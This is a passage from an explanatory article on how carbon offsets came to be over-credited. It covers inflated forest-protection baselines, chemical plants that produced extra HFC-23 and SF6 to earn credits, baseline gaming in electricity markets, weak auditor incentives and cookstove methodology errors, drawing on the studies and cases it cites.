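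The gain depends on how many methods the developer can try and how correlated their errors are. With seven independent estimates, the highest would be 1.35 standard deviations too high on average. The gain from four methods would fall to 0.73 standard deviations if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four relied on the same satellite images. This resembles the optimizer's curse, but the remedy is simpler because all the estimates describe the same forest. Reporting the average of the four independent estimates would remove the bias and halve the typical error, but a buyer who sees only the highest estimate can't calculate that average.

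A developer can get a high baseline without calculating all four and comparing them. A consultant who keeps revising a model until the project looks financially viable, and then stops, will tend to produce one.

### What six evaluations found

In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) combined six evaluations that had estimated baselines by measuring what happened on comparable land after the projects began. The evaluations cover 44 projects, or 45% of those producing credits by 2020. They are independent of the developers but not of one another, since Thales West led two and Alejandro Guizar-Coutiño led another two. Both are co-authors of the synthesis, and the Cambridge-based team behind it also contributed one of the evaluations.

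Deforestation was lower than in comparable areas at 36 of the 44 projects, although the reduction was statistically significant at only 12. It was higher at the other eight projects, significantly so at one. Across all the credits assessed, developers claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent evaluations estimated on average (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5).

For the average project, the ratio was 4.1 (2.7 to 7.0). The 10.7 is higher because it gives more weight to projects that claimed more, and some of the biggest issuers were among the worst. Without the nine largest, the ratio for the remaining projects falls to about 4.0. The 4.1 also omits projects where deforestation was higher than in comparable areas, since a ratio means little when the true effect is negative. The 10.7 is therefore the better measure of what a typical credit represents. Three projects,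 two in Madagascar and one in Peru, prevented more deforestation than they claimed.

A project can greatly reduce deforestation and still receive too many credits. In a 2023 technical review, Verra cited a 2022 evaluation by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues that found 47% less deforestation across 40 project sites in their first five years. But suppose a forest would have lost 0.4% of its area a year and a project halves that to 0.2%. If its developer had forecast losses of 1.2%, the project would earn credits for preventing 1.0% a year when it had prevented 0.2%, five times as many credits as it should.

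Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting*, used synthetic control to assess 52 projects in 12 countries. They found that 19% of projects had met their reported emissions targets and that the evidence supported 13.2% of tradable credits, a ratio of 7.6 tradable credits to each supported one. Results were better in Brazil and Africa than elsewhere. Tang and colleagues describe their findings as more favourable than earlier assessments, and 13.2% is higher than the roughly 9% implied by a ratio of 10.7. Probst and colleagues' figure for avoided deforestation was 25%. The highest of these estimates is almost three times the lowest, but even the highest leaves three quarters of the credits unsupported. The estimates also overlap, since Tang and colleagues' results are among the six sets that Swinfield and colleagues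 combined.

### Splitting the excess between land and forecast

Swinfield and colleagues could map the developer's reference area for 17 projects. On the whole, these areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest to begin with, both of which tend to go with more clearing. At one project in Peru, the average travel time to the nearest town with a health facility was 25.5 hours from inside the project and 13.8 hours from the reference area next to it. The project was 95% forested at the start, compared with 78% for the reference area. (One sentence in the paper's results gives the reference areas "lower exposure" to deforestation, but this appears to be a slip, because the data and the discussion both indicate higher exposure.)

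Satellite data showed that the median reference area lost 0.69% of its forest a year, compared with 0.41% for the control areas that the researchers had matched to the projects. With only 17 projects, the difference was not statistically significant. It may reflect timing as well as location, because the researchers measured the reference areas in the years before each project and the control areas after it began. A general fall in deforestation would also widen the gap.

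The team started from its own estimate of avoided deforestation and swapped in the developers' figures one at a time to measure how much each choice contributed to the over-crediting.

| Change made at each step | Median avoided deforestation (% a year) | Share of the total gap |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: independent estimate | 0.18 | |
| Use the developer's measurement of clearing inside the project | 0.20 | +2% |
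| Replace the control areas with the developer's reference area | 0.64 | +57% |
| Adjust the reference area for the developer's satellite maps | 0.35 | −37% |
| Use the developer's certified figure, including the forecast | 0.95 | +78% |

The reference area accounts for 57% of the excess and the forecast for 78%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the adjustment for satellite maps reduced the excess. The reference area added 0.44 percentage points, the forecast added 0.60, and another step added 0.02, for a total of 1.06. The satellite adjustment subtracted 0.29, which leaves 0.77, the gap between 0.18 and 0.95. Each share is the change from that step divided by 0.77.

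The split is much less certain than the total. Developers did not report how much clearing their own maps showed in the reference areas, so the researchers had to infer it. Inside the projects, the developers' maps typically showed 0.58 times as much clearing as the researchers' map, and the researchers assumed the same ratio for the reference areas. Without this adjustment, the last step runs from 0.64 to 0.95 and the forecast's share drops from 78% to 40%. The forecast's share is what remains after the other steps, so it includes any errors in them.

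Using medians adds to the uncertainty, because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. The median reference area lost 0.28 percentage points more forest a year than the median control area, but using reference areas instead of control areas raised median avoided deforestation by 0.44 points. Both the choice of land and the forecast appear to have inflated the baselines, but the evidence doesn't establish which mattered more.

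Swinfield and colleagues also found signs that, for most projects, another permitted rulebook, or the same one with different settings, could have given a more credible baseline. At four projects, VM0006 produced estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. The researchers conclude that flexible rules contributed to the excess, because developers and certifiers both earned more from higher estimates. A co-author writes in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world* (2026) that the choices "all leaned the same direction", sometimes inadvertently.

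### Whether satellite maps missed the deforestation

The industry's most detailed reply, *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects* (Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues, 2023), criticizes the satellite data used in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023), which evaluated 26 project sites in six countries. Several of the critics work for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one belonged to a Verra advisory group. They argue that Global Forest Change, the worldwide map used in the evaluation, misses so much clearing that successful projects look like failures. The map's website warns users not to calculate definitive areas by counting its pixels.

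The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *d* be the share of cleared land that the map correctly marks as cleared, and *f* the share of standing forest that it wrongly marks. If two areas of equal size have the same error rates, then

measured difference = true difference × (*d* − *f*)

Suppose a control area lost 1,000 hectares and the project lost 400, so the project prevented the loss of 600. The map's creators estimated *d* at 0.83 and *f* at 0.002 for wet tropical forest. With those rates, the map would show a difference of 497 hectares, an understatement of 17%. A study of drier parts of Africa found rates of 0.19 and 0.08, with which the map would show a difference of 66 hectares, an understatement of 89%.

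If every evaluation had understated the projects' effects by 17%, the true over-crediting ratio would be 8.9 instead of 10.7. If they had all understated the effects by 89%, the ratio would be about 1.2, and most of the over-crediting would disappear. The objection therefore holds only if the error was close to 89% across the sample, and the evidence for an error that large comes from dry woodland rather than rainforest.

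Swinfield and colleagues tested the claim that worldwide maps detect less clearing than the developers' own. In 36 project areas, they compared the developers' figures with a European Union map of tropical moist forest. The EU map showed more deforestation, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. This may be partly because it records short-lived disturbances, which developers can miss when they compare images from only two dates. When the researchers counted only lasting conversion to other land uses, the EU map's rates were lower and did not differ significantly from the developers'.

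This is good evidence against the general claim, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism by Mitchard and colleagues, which was of a different map. Three of the six evaluations used the EU map, two used Global Forest Change and one used a Brazilian map. The test also covered only the projects, because developers had not reported deforestation rates for the reference areas. This matters if a map's accuracy depends on the amount of clearing. *Debiasing Estimates of Global Forest Cover Loss* (Gordon, Stone and colleagues, 2026) checked widely used satellite measures in Africa against high-resolution images and found that they underestimate deforestation more where rates are higher. If control areas lose more forest than projects do, such an error would make the projects look less effective than they were.

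### Whether the independent comparisons were fair

Mitchard and colleagues also object to the land that West, Wunder and colleagues used for comparison in their independent study. Their main example is Mai Ndombe, the project whose developer had used a reference area 650 kilometres away. The independent study compared it with four areas, three in savanna woodland and one in rainforest more than 600 kilometres from the project. The whole project lay in a logging concession that it was meant to stop from becoming active, but none of the four areas was in a concession. Neither the developer's comparison nor the independent one is much evidence of what would have happened without this project.

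The critics also found that in 24 of 30 cases, the comparison failed at least one of two stricter tests of whether it had tracked the project's forest loss before the project started. Removing one filter from the method reversed the result for seven project areas. One area in Colombia went from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its comparison to 2,500 hectares more.

These are serious weaknesses in the estimates for single projects, but they explain less of the overall excess. Mitchard and colleagues identified two calculation errors in the study. One was comparing its results with the 89 million credits that developers had forecast rather than the 65 million that Verra had issued. They calculated that correcting both errors raises the real share of credits from 6.1% to only 9.8%. They also recommended matching individual pixels instead of whole areas. The Cambridge team's evaluation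 did this using the EU map and produced the 0.18% a year in the table above, less than a fifth of what the developers had claimed.

A hidden difference between projects and control areas could still bias every evaluation in the same direction. Verra argues that developers choose forests because they know of a local threat, such as a planned road or a new kind of farming, that satellite data doesn't show. Matched land without that threat would lose less forest than the project area would have lost without protection, so the project's effect would look too small. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong such hidden factors would have to be to close the gap between the developers' estimates and the researchers' estimates at 44 projects. They compared that strength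 with the effect of accessibility, one of the strongest known influences on deforestation.

To explain the excess credits at many of the projects, hidden factors would have to be implausibly strong. Swinfield and colleagues describe the required effect as several times that of the most influential measured factor. That comparison has limits, because the Cambridge team's evaluation measured accessibility by travel time to health care in 2019, after most of the projects had started, and this is an imperfect guide to the value of land for timber or farming. Local threats that researchers can't see may well explain the excess at some projects, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

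## How plants raised their own baselines by producing more waste gas

Some chemical plants earned credits for destroying a waste gas, so they could raise their baselines and earn more credits by producing more of the gas. Developers of tropical forest projects could also raise their baselines, by choosing a higher forecast of deforestation, but that choice did not change what happened to the forest.

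The gas is HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, which manufacturers use as a refrigerant and as a raw material for non-stick plastics. A plant typically makes 1.5 to 4 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, a proportion known as the waste ratio. Operators can lower the ratio by running the process more carefully, but they need an incinerator to destroy whatever HFC-23 is still produced. Where no law requires an incinerator, they usually release the gas into the air. The CDM therefore treated all the HFC-23 that a plant burned as gas the plant would otherwise have released.

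Regulators had good reason to assume that plants would not have burned the gas without payment. In *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (2016), Munnings, Leard and Bento knew of no plant in a developing country that had installed an incinerator outside the CDM. Unlike many Indian wind farms, these projects probably needed the credits. The weaker assumption was that plants would have produced the same amount of waste gas without the credits.

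### What an extra tonne was worth

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of CO2, so destroying it earned 11,700 credits. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost of destruction below €1 per tonne of CO2 equivalent and the peak credit price, in 2008, above €24. Even at a price of €10, the profit was large:

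- Revenue: 11,700 × €10 = €117,000
- Cost of destruction: at most 11,700 × €1 = €11,700
- Profit: at least €105,300

China taxed the revenue at 65%, which would still leave about €29,000 in profit. Before tax, a plant with a waste ratio of 3% would earn a carbon profit of about €3,160 on each tonne of HCFC-22, on top of what customers paid for it. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Note on AM0001* acknowledged that the credits could be worth more than the HCFC-22 itself.

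Without limits on what a plant could claim, the number of credits would be

credits = 11,700 × HCFC-22 output × waste ratio

An operator controls a plant's output and, within limits, its waste ratio. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year with a waste ratio of 2%. It burns 200 tonnes of HFC-23 and earns 2.34 million credits. If the operator lets the ratio rise to 3%, the plant burns 300 tonnes and earns 3.51 million credits, although it has prevented no more emissions than before. The extra 1.17 million credits come from baseline error that the plant created.

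The incinerator destroys the extra gas, so the harm to the climate comes from the use of the spurious credits, as Yeo explains in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (2015).

### How caps limit the incentive

CDM regulators recognised the danger early and added two caps to the third version of the HFC-23 rulebook. They based both on each plant's record in a reference period that ended in 2004. One cap limited the waste ratio to the plant's lowest recorded value, or to 3% if that was lower. The other limited the HCFC-22 output eligible for credits to the plant's highest annual figure. Together they set a ceiling:

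maximum annual credits = 11,700 × capped output × capped waste ratio

Each tonne of HFC-23 that a plant destroys earns 11,700 credits until the plant reaches the ceiling, after which destroying another tonne costs money and earns nothing. The caps therefore completely remove the incentive to produce extra gas only if the ceiling is no higher than what the plant would have produced without the scheme. An operator that could cheaply reduce its waste ratio to 1.5% has a reason not to if it can earn credits up to 3%. Likewise, a plant that is losing customers has a reason to keep making HCFC-22 until it reaches the output cap.

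Regulators also excluded plants that had not operated for at least three years of the reference period, so nobody could build a new plant to collect credits. But they announced the HFC-23 programme in 2003 and still counted production through 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Wara, who found evidence that plants raised their output or waste ratios before the reference period ended. A single year of high output could raise the production cap for the whole crediting period of seven or ten years. The ratio cap was harder to inflate because it used the lowest value, and operators could not change the values from years before the announcement.

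### How production followed the credits

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) used registered plants' own records to compare periods when the plants could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 with periods when they could not. The plants produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits. Their total HCFC-22 output also appeared to depend mainly on the CDM's rules.

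The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, described the same pattern at individual plants (EIA 2010). Two plants had lower waste ratios when they could claim no credits. At several others, annual HCFC-22 output matched the amount eligible for credits, whereas before the scheme it had been lower or more variable. Munnings and colleagues identified a Chinese plant that sharply reduced or stopped production when it could earn no more credits for the period, and a Mexican plant that behaved similarly.

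Demand for refrigerant is unlikely to explain why a plant would pause production when it reaches its credit limit, because customers have no reason to stop buying then. But the plant might save its annual maintenance for that time, so a pause is not evidence of how much it would have produced over a whole year without the scheme. Schneider concluded only that the claimed reductions "may partly not be real", and proposed a much stricter limit on the waste ratio.

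The CDM later lowered the limit to 1%. The campaign group CDM Watch (2011) argued that this was still too generous for existing projects, which had already paid for their incinerators and could run them for less than $0.10 per tonne of CO2 equivalent. At 1%, each tonne of HCFC-22 earns 117 credits, worth €1,170 at €10 each. CDM Watch calculated that credit revenue could exceed the cost of producing the HCFC-22, and wanted a limit of 0.2%.

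### What happened when Russian plants dropped the caps

Russia is a clearer test because some of its plants began with the caps and later dropped them. The plants earned credits through Joint Implementation, a Kyoto scheme for industrialised countries in which the host government approved most projects. Two sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, each had one plant making HCFC-22 and another making sulphur hexafluoride (SF6). SF6 insulates electrical equipment, and under the Kyoto rules a tonne of it counted as 23,900 tonnes of CO2. Some SF6 escapes in the waste gas during production, and the sites earned credits for burning it.

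*Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) draws on Schneider and Kollmuss's earlier study of the plants' monitoring data. Three of the four plants initially followed the CDM's safeguards. In June 2011 the projects abandoned them and backdated the change to January 2010, at a time when credits sold for more than €10. From the second quarter of 2011, waste gas production at these plants rose abruptly, beyond both their historical records and their own projections.

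The fourth plant, which made SF6 in Perm, never had safeguards. Its waste SF6 rose from 2% of its useful output before it could earn credits to 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Burning the waste from making 100 tonnes of useful SF6 would therefore earn about 404,000 credits instead of 48,000.

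Across the four plants, most of the increase in waste gas came from producing more of it per unit of product rather than from higher output, so growing demand for the products can't explain most of the increase. Kollmuss and colleagues report that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66% to 79% of those issued for periods without safeguards. This implies that roughly three to five credits were issued for every one justified.

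The timing is the best evidence that credits caused the increase, because waste production rose at each plant when making more gas became profitable. But the four cases are not fully independent, since two plants shared each site and both sites later carried the HaloPolymer name. The Perm SF6 project won approval only in 2011 or 2012 and then claimed credits back to 2008, so its operator would have had to expect credits years in advance for them to explain the increase. This is plausible, because the project's description in a document from the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC, 2011) states that the company considered credit income when it decided to start destroying the gas.

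Kollmuss and colleagues write only that the data "suggest" operators made more waste gas to earn credits. Several monitoring reports are missing, and others contain physically impossible negative figures for leaks. Russia's national inventory put SF6 emissions at no more than 53 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2007, yet the projects' claimed reductions were between 93 and 199 tonnes a year. There is therefore some doubt about how much extra gas the plants actually made, though credits for gas that existed only on paper would have been equally worthless.

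### Whether under-crediting cancelled the excess

Caps can also be set too low. If a plant would have released 300 tonnes of HFC-23 without the scheme but can claim credits for only 200, destroying all 300 includes 100 tonnes of reductions that no buyer can use to offset its own emissions. Munnings and colleagues, writing for the American think tank Resources for the Future, argue that such under-crediting roughly balanced the over-crediting in the CDM. Regulators had used each plant's lowest waste ratio and held its production cap constant while demand for HCFC-22 grew. Credits were so profitable that plants joined even though part of their reduction earned no credits.

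The economists examined 11 projects in China and one in Mexico between 2006 and 2013. They compared the plants' assigned baselines with three projections of what they would have emitted without the CDM. The table gives figures, in tonnes of HFC-23, for the case they consider closest to how the scheme operated.

| Projected emissions without credits | Credited but not real | Real but not credited | Net effect on emissions |
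|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

The near-perfect balance in the middle row depends on one expert's suggestion that a typical plant's emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2007 and then stopped growing. The low projection assumes that plants would have gradually installed incinerators without the CDM, although the economists knew of none that did. The high projection applies the growth expected across all developing countries, including growth from new plants, to plants that already existed, which implies that their emissions would have nearly tripled between 2002 and 2013. Across all cases, the economists' results range from a net increase of 147 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent to a net decrease of 555 million.

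The study also assumes that plants burned all their waste gas, including the part that earned no credits. Monitoring reports support this, and an earlier analysis that the economists cite found plants destroyed about 20% more gas than they were credited for. But plants may have produced some of that gas only because of the scheme, so the 20% can't be counted as under-crediting without a separate estimate of the baseline.

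Even if the totals did balance, plants still had an incentive to produce more waste gas. The economists also modelled a CDM in which no plant had inflated its record during the reference period. With the intermediate projection, net emissions fell by 5,129 tonnes of HFC-23 in that model, compared with 15 tonnes in the scheme as it operated. On these figures, the higher baselines eliminated almost all of the safety margin created by the caps, a loss equivalent to about 76 million tonnes of CO2. Some of the difference may reflect ordinary growth, because Chinese output was rising faster than the projection assumed. The results also don't apply to the Russian plants, which had no caps when most of the excess arose. They don't easily extend to other offsets either, since few projects are cheap enough for a developer to make large reductions without payment.

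### Why a regulator may pay for avoidable waste

A regulator who knows that a plant is producing gas for the credits may still find it hard to withhold them. Calel (2011) shows why with a two-step game in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article of the same title. The plant first decides whether to produce. If it does, the regulator decides whether to issue credits for destroying the waste gas. The plant burns the gas if it gets the credits and releases it otherwise, so once production has started, the regulator prefers to issue them. The plant can predict this, which means a threat to withhold credits is not credible.

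The game leaves out what buyers do with the credits. If a buyer under an emissions cap uses every credit, its extra emissions equal the amount the plant destroys, so paying the plant no longer lowers total emissions. A regulator who counted the buyer's extra emissions would have no climate reason to give in. Calel also doubted that the CDM could commit to issuing fewer credits, but the CDM did tighten the waste-ratio limit. The European Union and New Zealand barred companies in their carbon markets from using HFC-23 credits.

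Calel suggested that a multilateral fund could pay directly for destroying HFC-23. Governments later chose a rule that doesn't need a baseline. Since 2020, the Kigali Amendment to the treaty that protects the ozone layer has required participating countries to capture and destroy the gas. Years of crediting had not solved the problem, as EIA reports that global emissions had reached a record 17,300 tonnes in 2019.

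### The general condition, and an example from electricity

A party has influence over its baseline whenever the baseline depends on that party's past or present actions. Write *B* for the baseline and *E* for actual emissions. If an action changes them by Δ*B* and Δ*E*, it changes the number of credits by

Δ*B* − Δ*E*

With a fixed baseline, Δ*B* is zero. But when an HFC-23 plant below its cap makes and burns another tonne of the gas, its baseline *B* rises by 11,700 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while its actual emissions *E* barely change. Raising the baseline is profitable if the extra credits over every period it covers are worth more than the action costs. Baselines set from past behaviour can therefore be especially valuable to manipulate, because a short effort may raise payments for a long time.

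Electricity markets that pay customers to use less power have the same problem. A grid operator has to estimate how much a customer would have used, often from its recent consumption. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how the industrial gas company Linde took advantage of this at an Indiana plant that could draw up to 330 megawatts. The grid operator calculated the plant's baseline from its average use on certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out days when the operator had accepted the plant's offer to cut demand. This stops a genuine cut from lowering later baselines, but it also lets an inflated baseline persist.

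Linde worked out that seven days of high consumption would set the baseline for the next 38 days. It ran the plant at high consumption for about a week without offering any reduction, then returned to a lower level it had already planned and collected payments for the difference. If a customer raised its use by 50 megawatts for seven days and then claimed a 50-megawatt reduction around the clock for 38 days, it would be paid for about 5.4 times the electricity it had wasted.

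From 2020, Linde also ran some equipment solely to increase its electricity use, and released the distilled gases back into the air. In the 2024 settlement it agreed to give up $48.5 million in payments and pay a $10.5 million penalty. It accepted the commission's account of the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

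## Why auditors and registries did not catch the excess

Verifiers approved the inflated forest baselines, the wind farms that didn't need support and the Russian plants' extra waste gas. They did so because they worked for the developers whose claims they checked, and because the rules allowed many of the largest errors.

### What a verifier has to check

A developer hires an auditor from the firms that the programme has accredited. The auditor first validates the project by checking that its design and baseline follow the methodology. The same firm or another one then periodically verifies the measured results. Both checks test whether the project follows the programme's rules, and a project can follow them fully and still have a baseline that is far too high.

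In the invented forest from earlier, the developer's measurement of actual emissions was 1,200 tons too low and the forecast was 40,000 tons too high. A verifier can find the measurement error by surveying the forest or reclassifying the satellite images. For the forecast, a verifier can only confirm that the developer drew the reference area as the rules allow, used the right years and did the sums correctly. If those checks succeed, the forecast passes, even though its error is about 33 times the measurement error.

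Under Verra's standard, verifiers must object when errors total more than 5% of a typical project's claimed reductions. For 50,000 credits, the limit is 2,500 tons. The 40,000-ton baseline error does not count towards it, because the standard does not treat a baseline as wrong if the developer followed a permitted method. Most first-generation forest baselines also stayed fixed for ten years once a verifier had validated them. In later audits, verifiers compared new clearing with the old forecast without reassessing the forecast, which helps explain how Kariba, a large forest project in Zimbabwe, passed five audits.

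Some questions can be only partly checked, such as whether a wind farm would be unprofitable without credits. Verifiers may reject an implausible answer, but they depend on the developer's figures and their own judgement, so their incentives matter most on these questions.

### Who gains from approval

A verifier that refuses a claim may lose the client to a more lenient firm. If it cared only about money, it would approve a doubtful claim whenever

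future profit lost by refusing > chance of detection × cost of detection

Suppose a verification firm expects $100,000 in profit from a client's future work and would lose $2 million if it lost its accreditation. Approving an inflated claim is then profitable unless the chance of detection is above 5%. A second inspection could expose a false measurement, but the chance of detection is close to zero for a biased forecast that the rules permit, because the verifier can show that it followed them.

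Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reports on work by Cynthia Giles, a former US Environmental Protection Agency official, and the law professor Cary Coglianese, who attribute auditors' failures to both financial incentives and unconscious bias towards the client.

Registries could act as a second check, but they charge a fee for each credit they issue. At an illustrative $0.20 per credit, a registry would earn $10,000 from the invented forest's 50,000 credits, compared with $2,000 from the 10,000 it should have received. A registry may lose buyers if they stop trusting its credits. But it collects its fee when it issues them, while any loss of trust comes years later and affects the whole programme. Giles and Coglianese add that many buyers benefit too, because generous crediting makes credits cheap. The climate news outlet Drilled quotes them as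 writing that sellers, buyers and registries "all gain when projects claim more credits".

According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits significantly. In Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025), Giles calls this evidence of a "structural problem".

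The 64% shows that the failures were not confined to a few rogue firms, but it doesn't measure how often auditors fail. The researchers chose the 95 projects because they were already known to be bad, and a firm that audits many projects will probably approve a bad one eventually. If one project in 20 were badly over-credited and every audit missed the problem, a firm that had validated 20 random projects would have a 64% chance of having approved at least one badly over-credited project.

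### When host governments had little reason to check

Joint Implementation, the Kyoto scheme that credited the Russian plants, issued almost 872 million credits, about a third of all Kyoto offsets. Of these, 97% came through Track 1, where nobody supervised the auditors and host governments could largely write their own rules and approve projects without international review. A United Nations committee reviewed the projects on Track 2.

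Kollmuss and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 projects and judged from public documents whether each would have happened without credits. They found the claim of additionality implausible for projects that had earned 73% of the sample's credits, and questionable for projects that had earned another 12%. They acknowledge that these judgements were subjective. Only 43% of the projects had implausible claims, so the larger projects tended to have weaker claims.

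Some warning signs were easy to see. Projects to prevent fires in Ukrainian coal-waste heaps, usually by extracting the leftover coal, earned 26% of all credits. Almost all of them registered in 2012 but had started at least four years earlier, so the credits probably did not prompt them. For many of them, developers argued that the project was additional because it resembled an approved one, which had itself been justified by its resemblance to another.

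The heap projects' baselines also implied that, together, the projects had produced about 30% of all Ukrainian coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues consider highly unrealistic. An audit of one project could miss this, because a verifier looking at a single heap would have no reason to add up the claims of the other 77, and only the programme or the government had all the files.

The scheme was supposed to give governments a reason to be strict about issuing credits. Each country had a fixed number of emission allowances under the Kyoto Protocol and had to cancel one for every credit it issued. If a country that needed all its allowances issued 100 worthless credits, it would have to cut its own emissions by another 100 tons, and the world total would not change. But Russian and Ukrainian industry had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, leaving both countries with far more allowances than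 they needed. They could cancel 100 spare allowances without cutting their own emissions, while the buyer of the credits emitted another 100 tons.

About 95% of the credits came from countries with a large surplus of emissions allowances. Multiplying 872 million by 73% and by 95% gives about 605 million tons, close to the researchers' estimate that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tons. This assumes the sample is representative and the spare allowances would otherwise have gone unused. European companies had used more than 560 million of the credits by April 2015, so much of the damage was to the EU's own emissions target.

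Auditors risked almost nothing by approving weak claims on Track 1. Most host countries used auditors accredited for Track 2, but the UN committee monitored only their Track 2 work, so the chance of detection in the inequality above was close to zero even for mistakes an auditor could have found. Kollmuss and colleagues report that auditors often missed obvious mistakes and inconsistencies, and that many of their written opinions were very brief.

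The results also differed between auditors. Bureau Veritas worked on projects that generated 78% of the credits. In the sample, 77% of the projects it had assessed made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12% of those that other firms had assessed. It may have been more lenient, or developers with weak projects may have sought it out. Its share of the work also grew towards the end, when Ukraine and Russia were approving many doubtful projects, so the comparison can't separate the auditor's standards from the quality of its clients' projects. A Bureau Veritas spokeswoman told Carbon Pulse that she was not aware of the research (*Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*, 2015).

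Publishing the documents did not prevent the problem either. Ukraine was unusually open with its project files, yet most of the credits it issued were doubtful. Konrad Raeschke-Kessler, vice-chair of the UN committee, told Carbon Pulse that the study supported the committee's advice since 2011 to put every project under international oversight. Project types with plausible claims made up a larger share of Track 2, but that track issued only 3% of the credits, so it provides limited evidence about the effect of oversight.

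### How modest overstatements multiply in cookstove projects

In cookstove projects, no single figure has to be outrageous for the total to be far too high. Developers give or sell households a stove that burns less wood, and claim credits for the wood saved. The calculation is roughly

credits per stove = wood saved by a stove in use × share of stoves in use × share of wood that does not grow back × CO2 per ton of wood

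The third term is included because new trees reabsorb the CO2 from wood that grows back. Only the rest, called the fraction of non-renewable biomass, adds to the CO2 in the air over time.

The table gives invented figures for one stove over a year.

| Input | Developer's figure | Real figure | Overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood saved by a stove in use | 3 tons | 2 tons | 1.5 |
| Share of stoves in use | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
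| Share of wood that does not grow back | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Non-renewable wood saved per stove | 2.16 tons | 0.48 tons | 4.5 |

The last row multiplies the three inputs, so the errors multiply too (1.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 4.5). Even if each input were only 30% too high, the project would earn 2.2 times the credits it should.

In *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (2024), Annelise Gill-Wiehl, Daniel Kammen and Barbara Haya compared the values that projects had used under five methodologies with published research and their own analysis. They estimated that the projects in their sample had received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. Three inputs multiplied together, each 2.1 times too high, would produce that ratio. Probst and colleagues estimated that 11% of cookstove credits were real, but they relied largely on this study, so their estimate is not a separate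 confirmation.

A verifier can check some of these inputs better than others. Visits can show whether a household uses its new stove, although people may say what they think the visitor wants to hear, and many also keep cooking on the old stove. The wood saved depends on how much the household would have burned without the new stove, which nobody can observe.

Estimates of the share of wood that does not grow back come from models of whole regions, and Gill-Wiehl and colleagues found that this share contributed most to the excess. The CDM's default values for several African countries were above 80%, whereas *The carbon footprint of traditional woodfuels* (Robert Bailis and colleagues, 2015) estimated that 27% to 34% of the wood harvested for fuel worldwide was harvested unsustainably. A verifier who found the official default in a project's spreadsheet would have had to accept it. The independent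 value also comes from a model, so the 9.2 figure is less reliable for any one project than for the whole sample.

Direct measurement greatly reduced over-crediting. The estimated over-crediting ratio was 1.5 under a Gold Standard methodology that tracks fuel use with meters or sales records.

### Alleged fraud at C-Quest Capital

The invented stove project can earn excess credits without anyone lying, but the case against C-Quest Capital, an American developer of cookstove projects, involves alleged deception. In October 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged its former chief executive and its former head of carbon accounting with fraud. They alleged that the company had manipulated survey data to make its stoves appear to save more fuel than they did. Its former chief operating officer had pleaded guilty and was cooperating. The charges against the other two were unproven when prosecutors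 announced them.

Prosecutors declined to charge the company, which had reported the problem itself, cooperated and agreed to cancel credits. It paid a $1 million penalty to the US commodities regulator.

An audit can find false survey results, since a verifier can return to the same households and ask again. In this case, the authorities learned of them through the company's own disclosure rather than a routine audit. But convicting everyone who falsifies data would barely change the ratio of 9.2, because that estimate concerns values that the methodologies allowed.

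### What changed when plants could no longer choose their auditor

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that different incentives can make auditors more honest. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as carbon developers do.

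The economists worked with the state regulator and 473 factories over two years. About half the factories, picked at random, kept the old system. For the others, the team made several changes at once:

- It assigned auditors to factories at random.
- It paid them a flat fee from a common pool.
- It sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, it paid auditors more for accurate readings.

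Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors. Factories audited under the new system also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

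With random assignment and the common pool, auditors no longer lost clients by reporting violations, and the repeat measurements made false reports riskier. The economists introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

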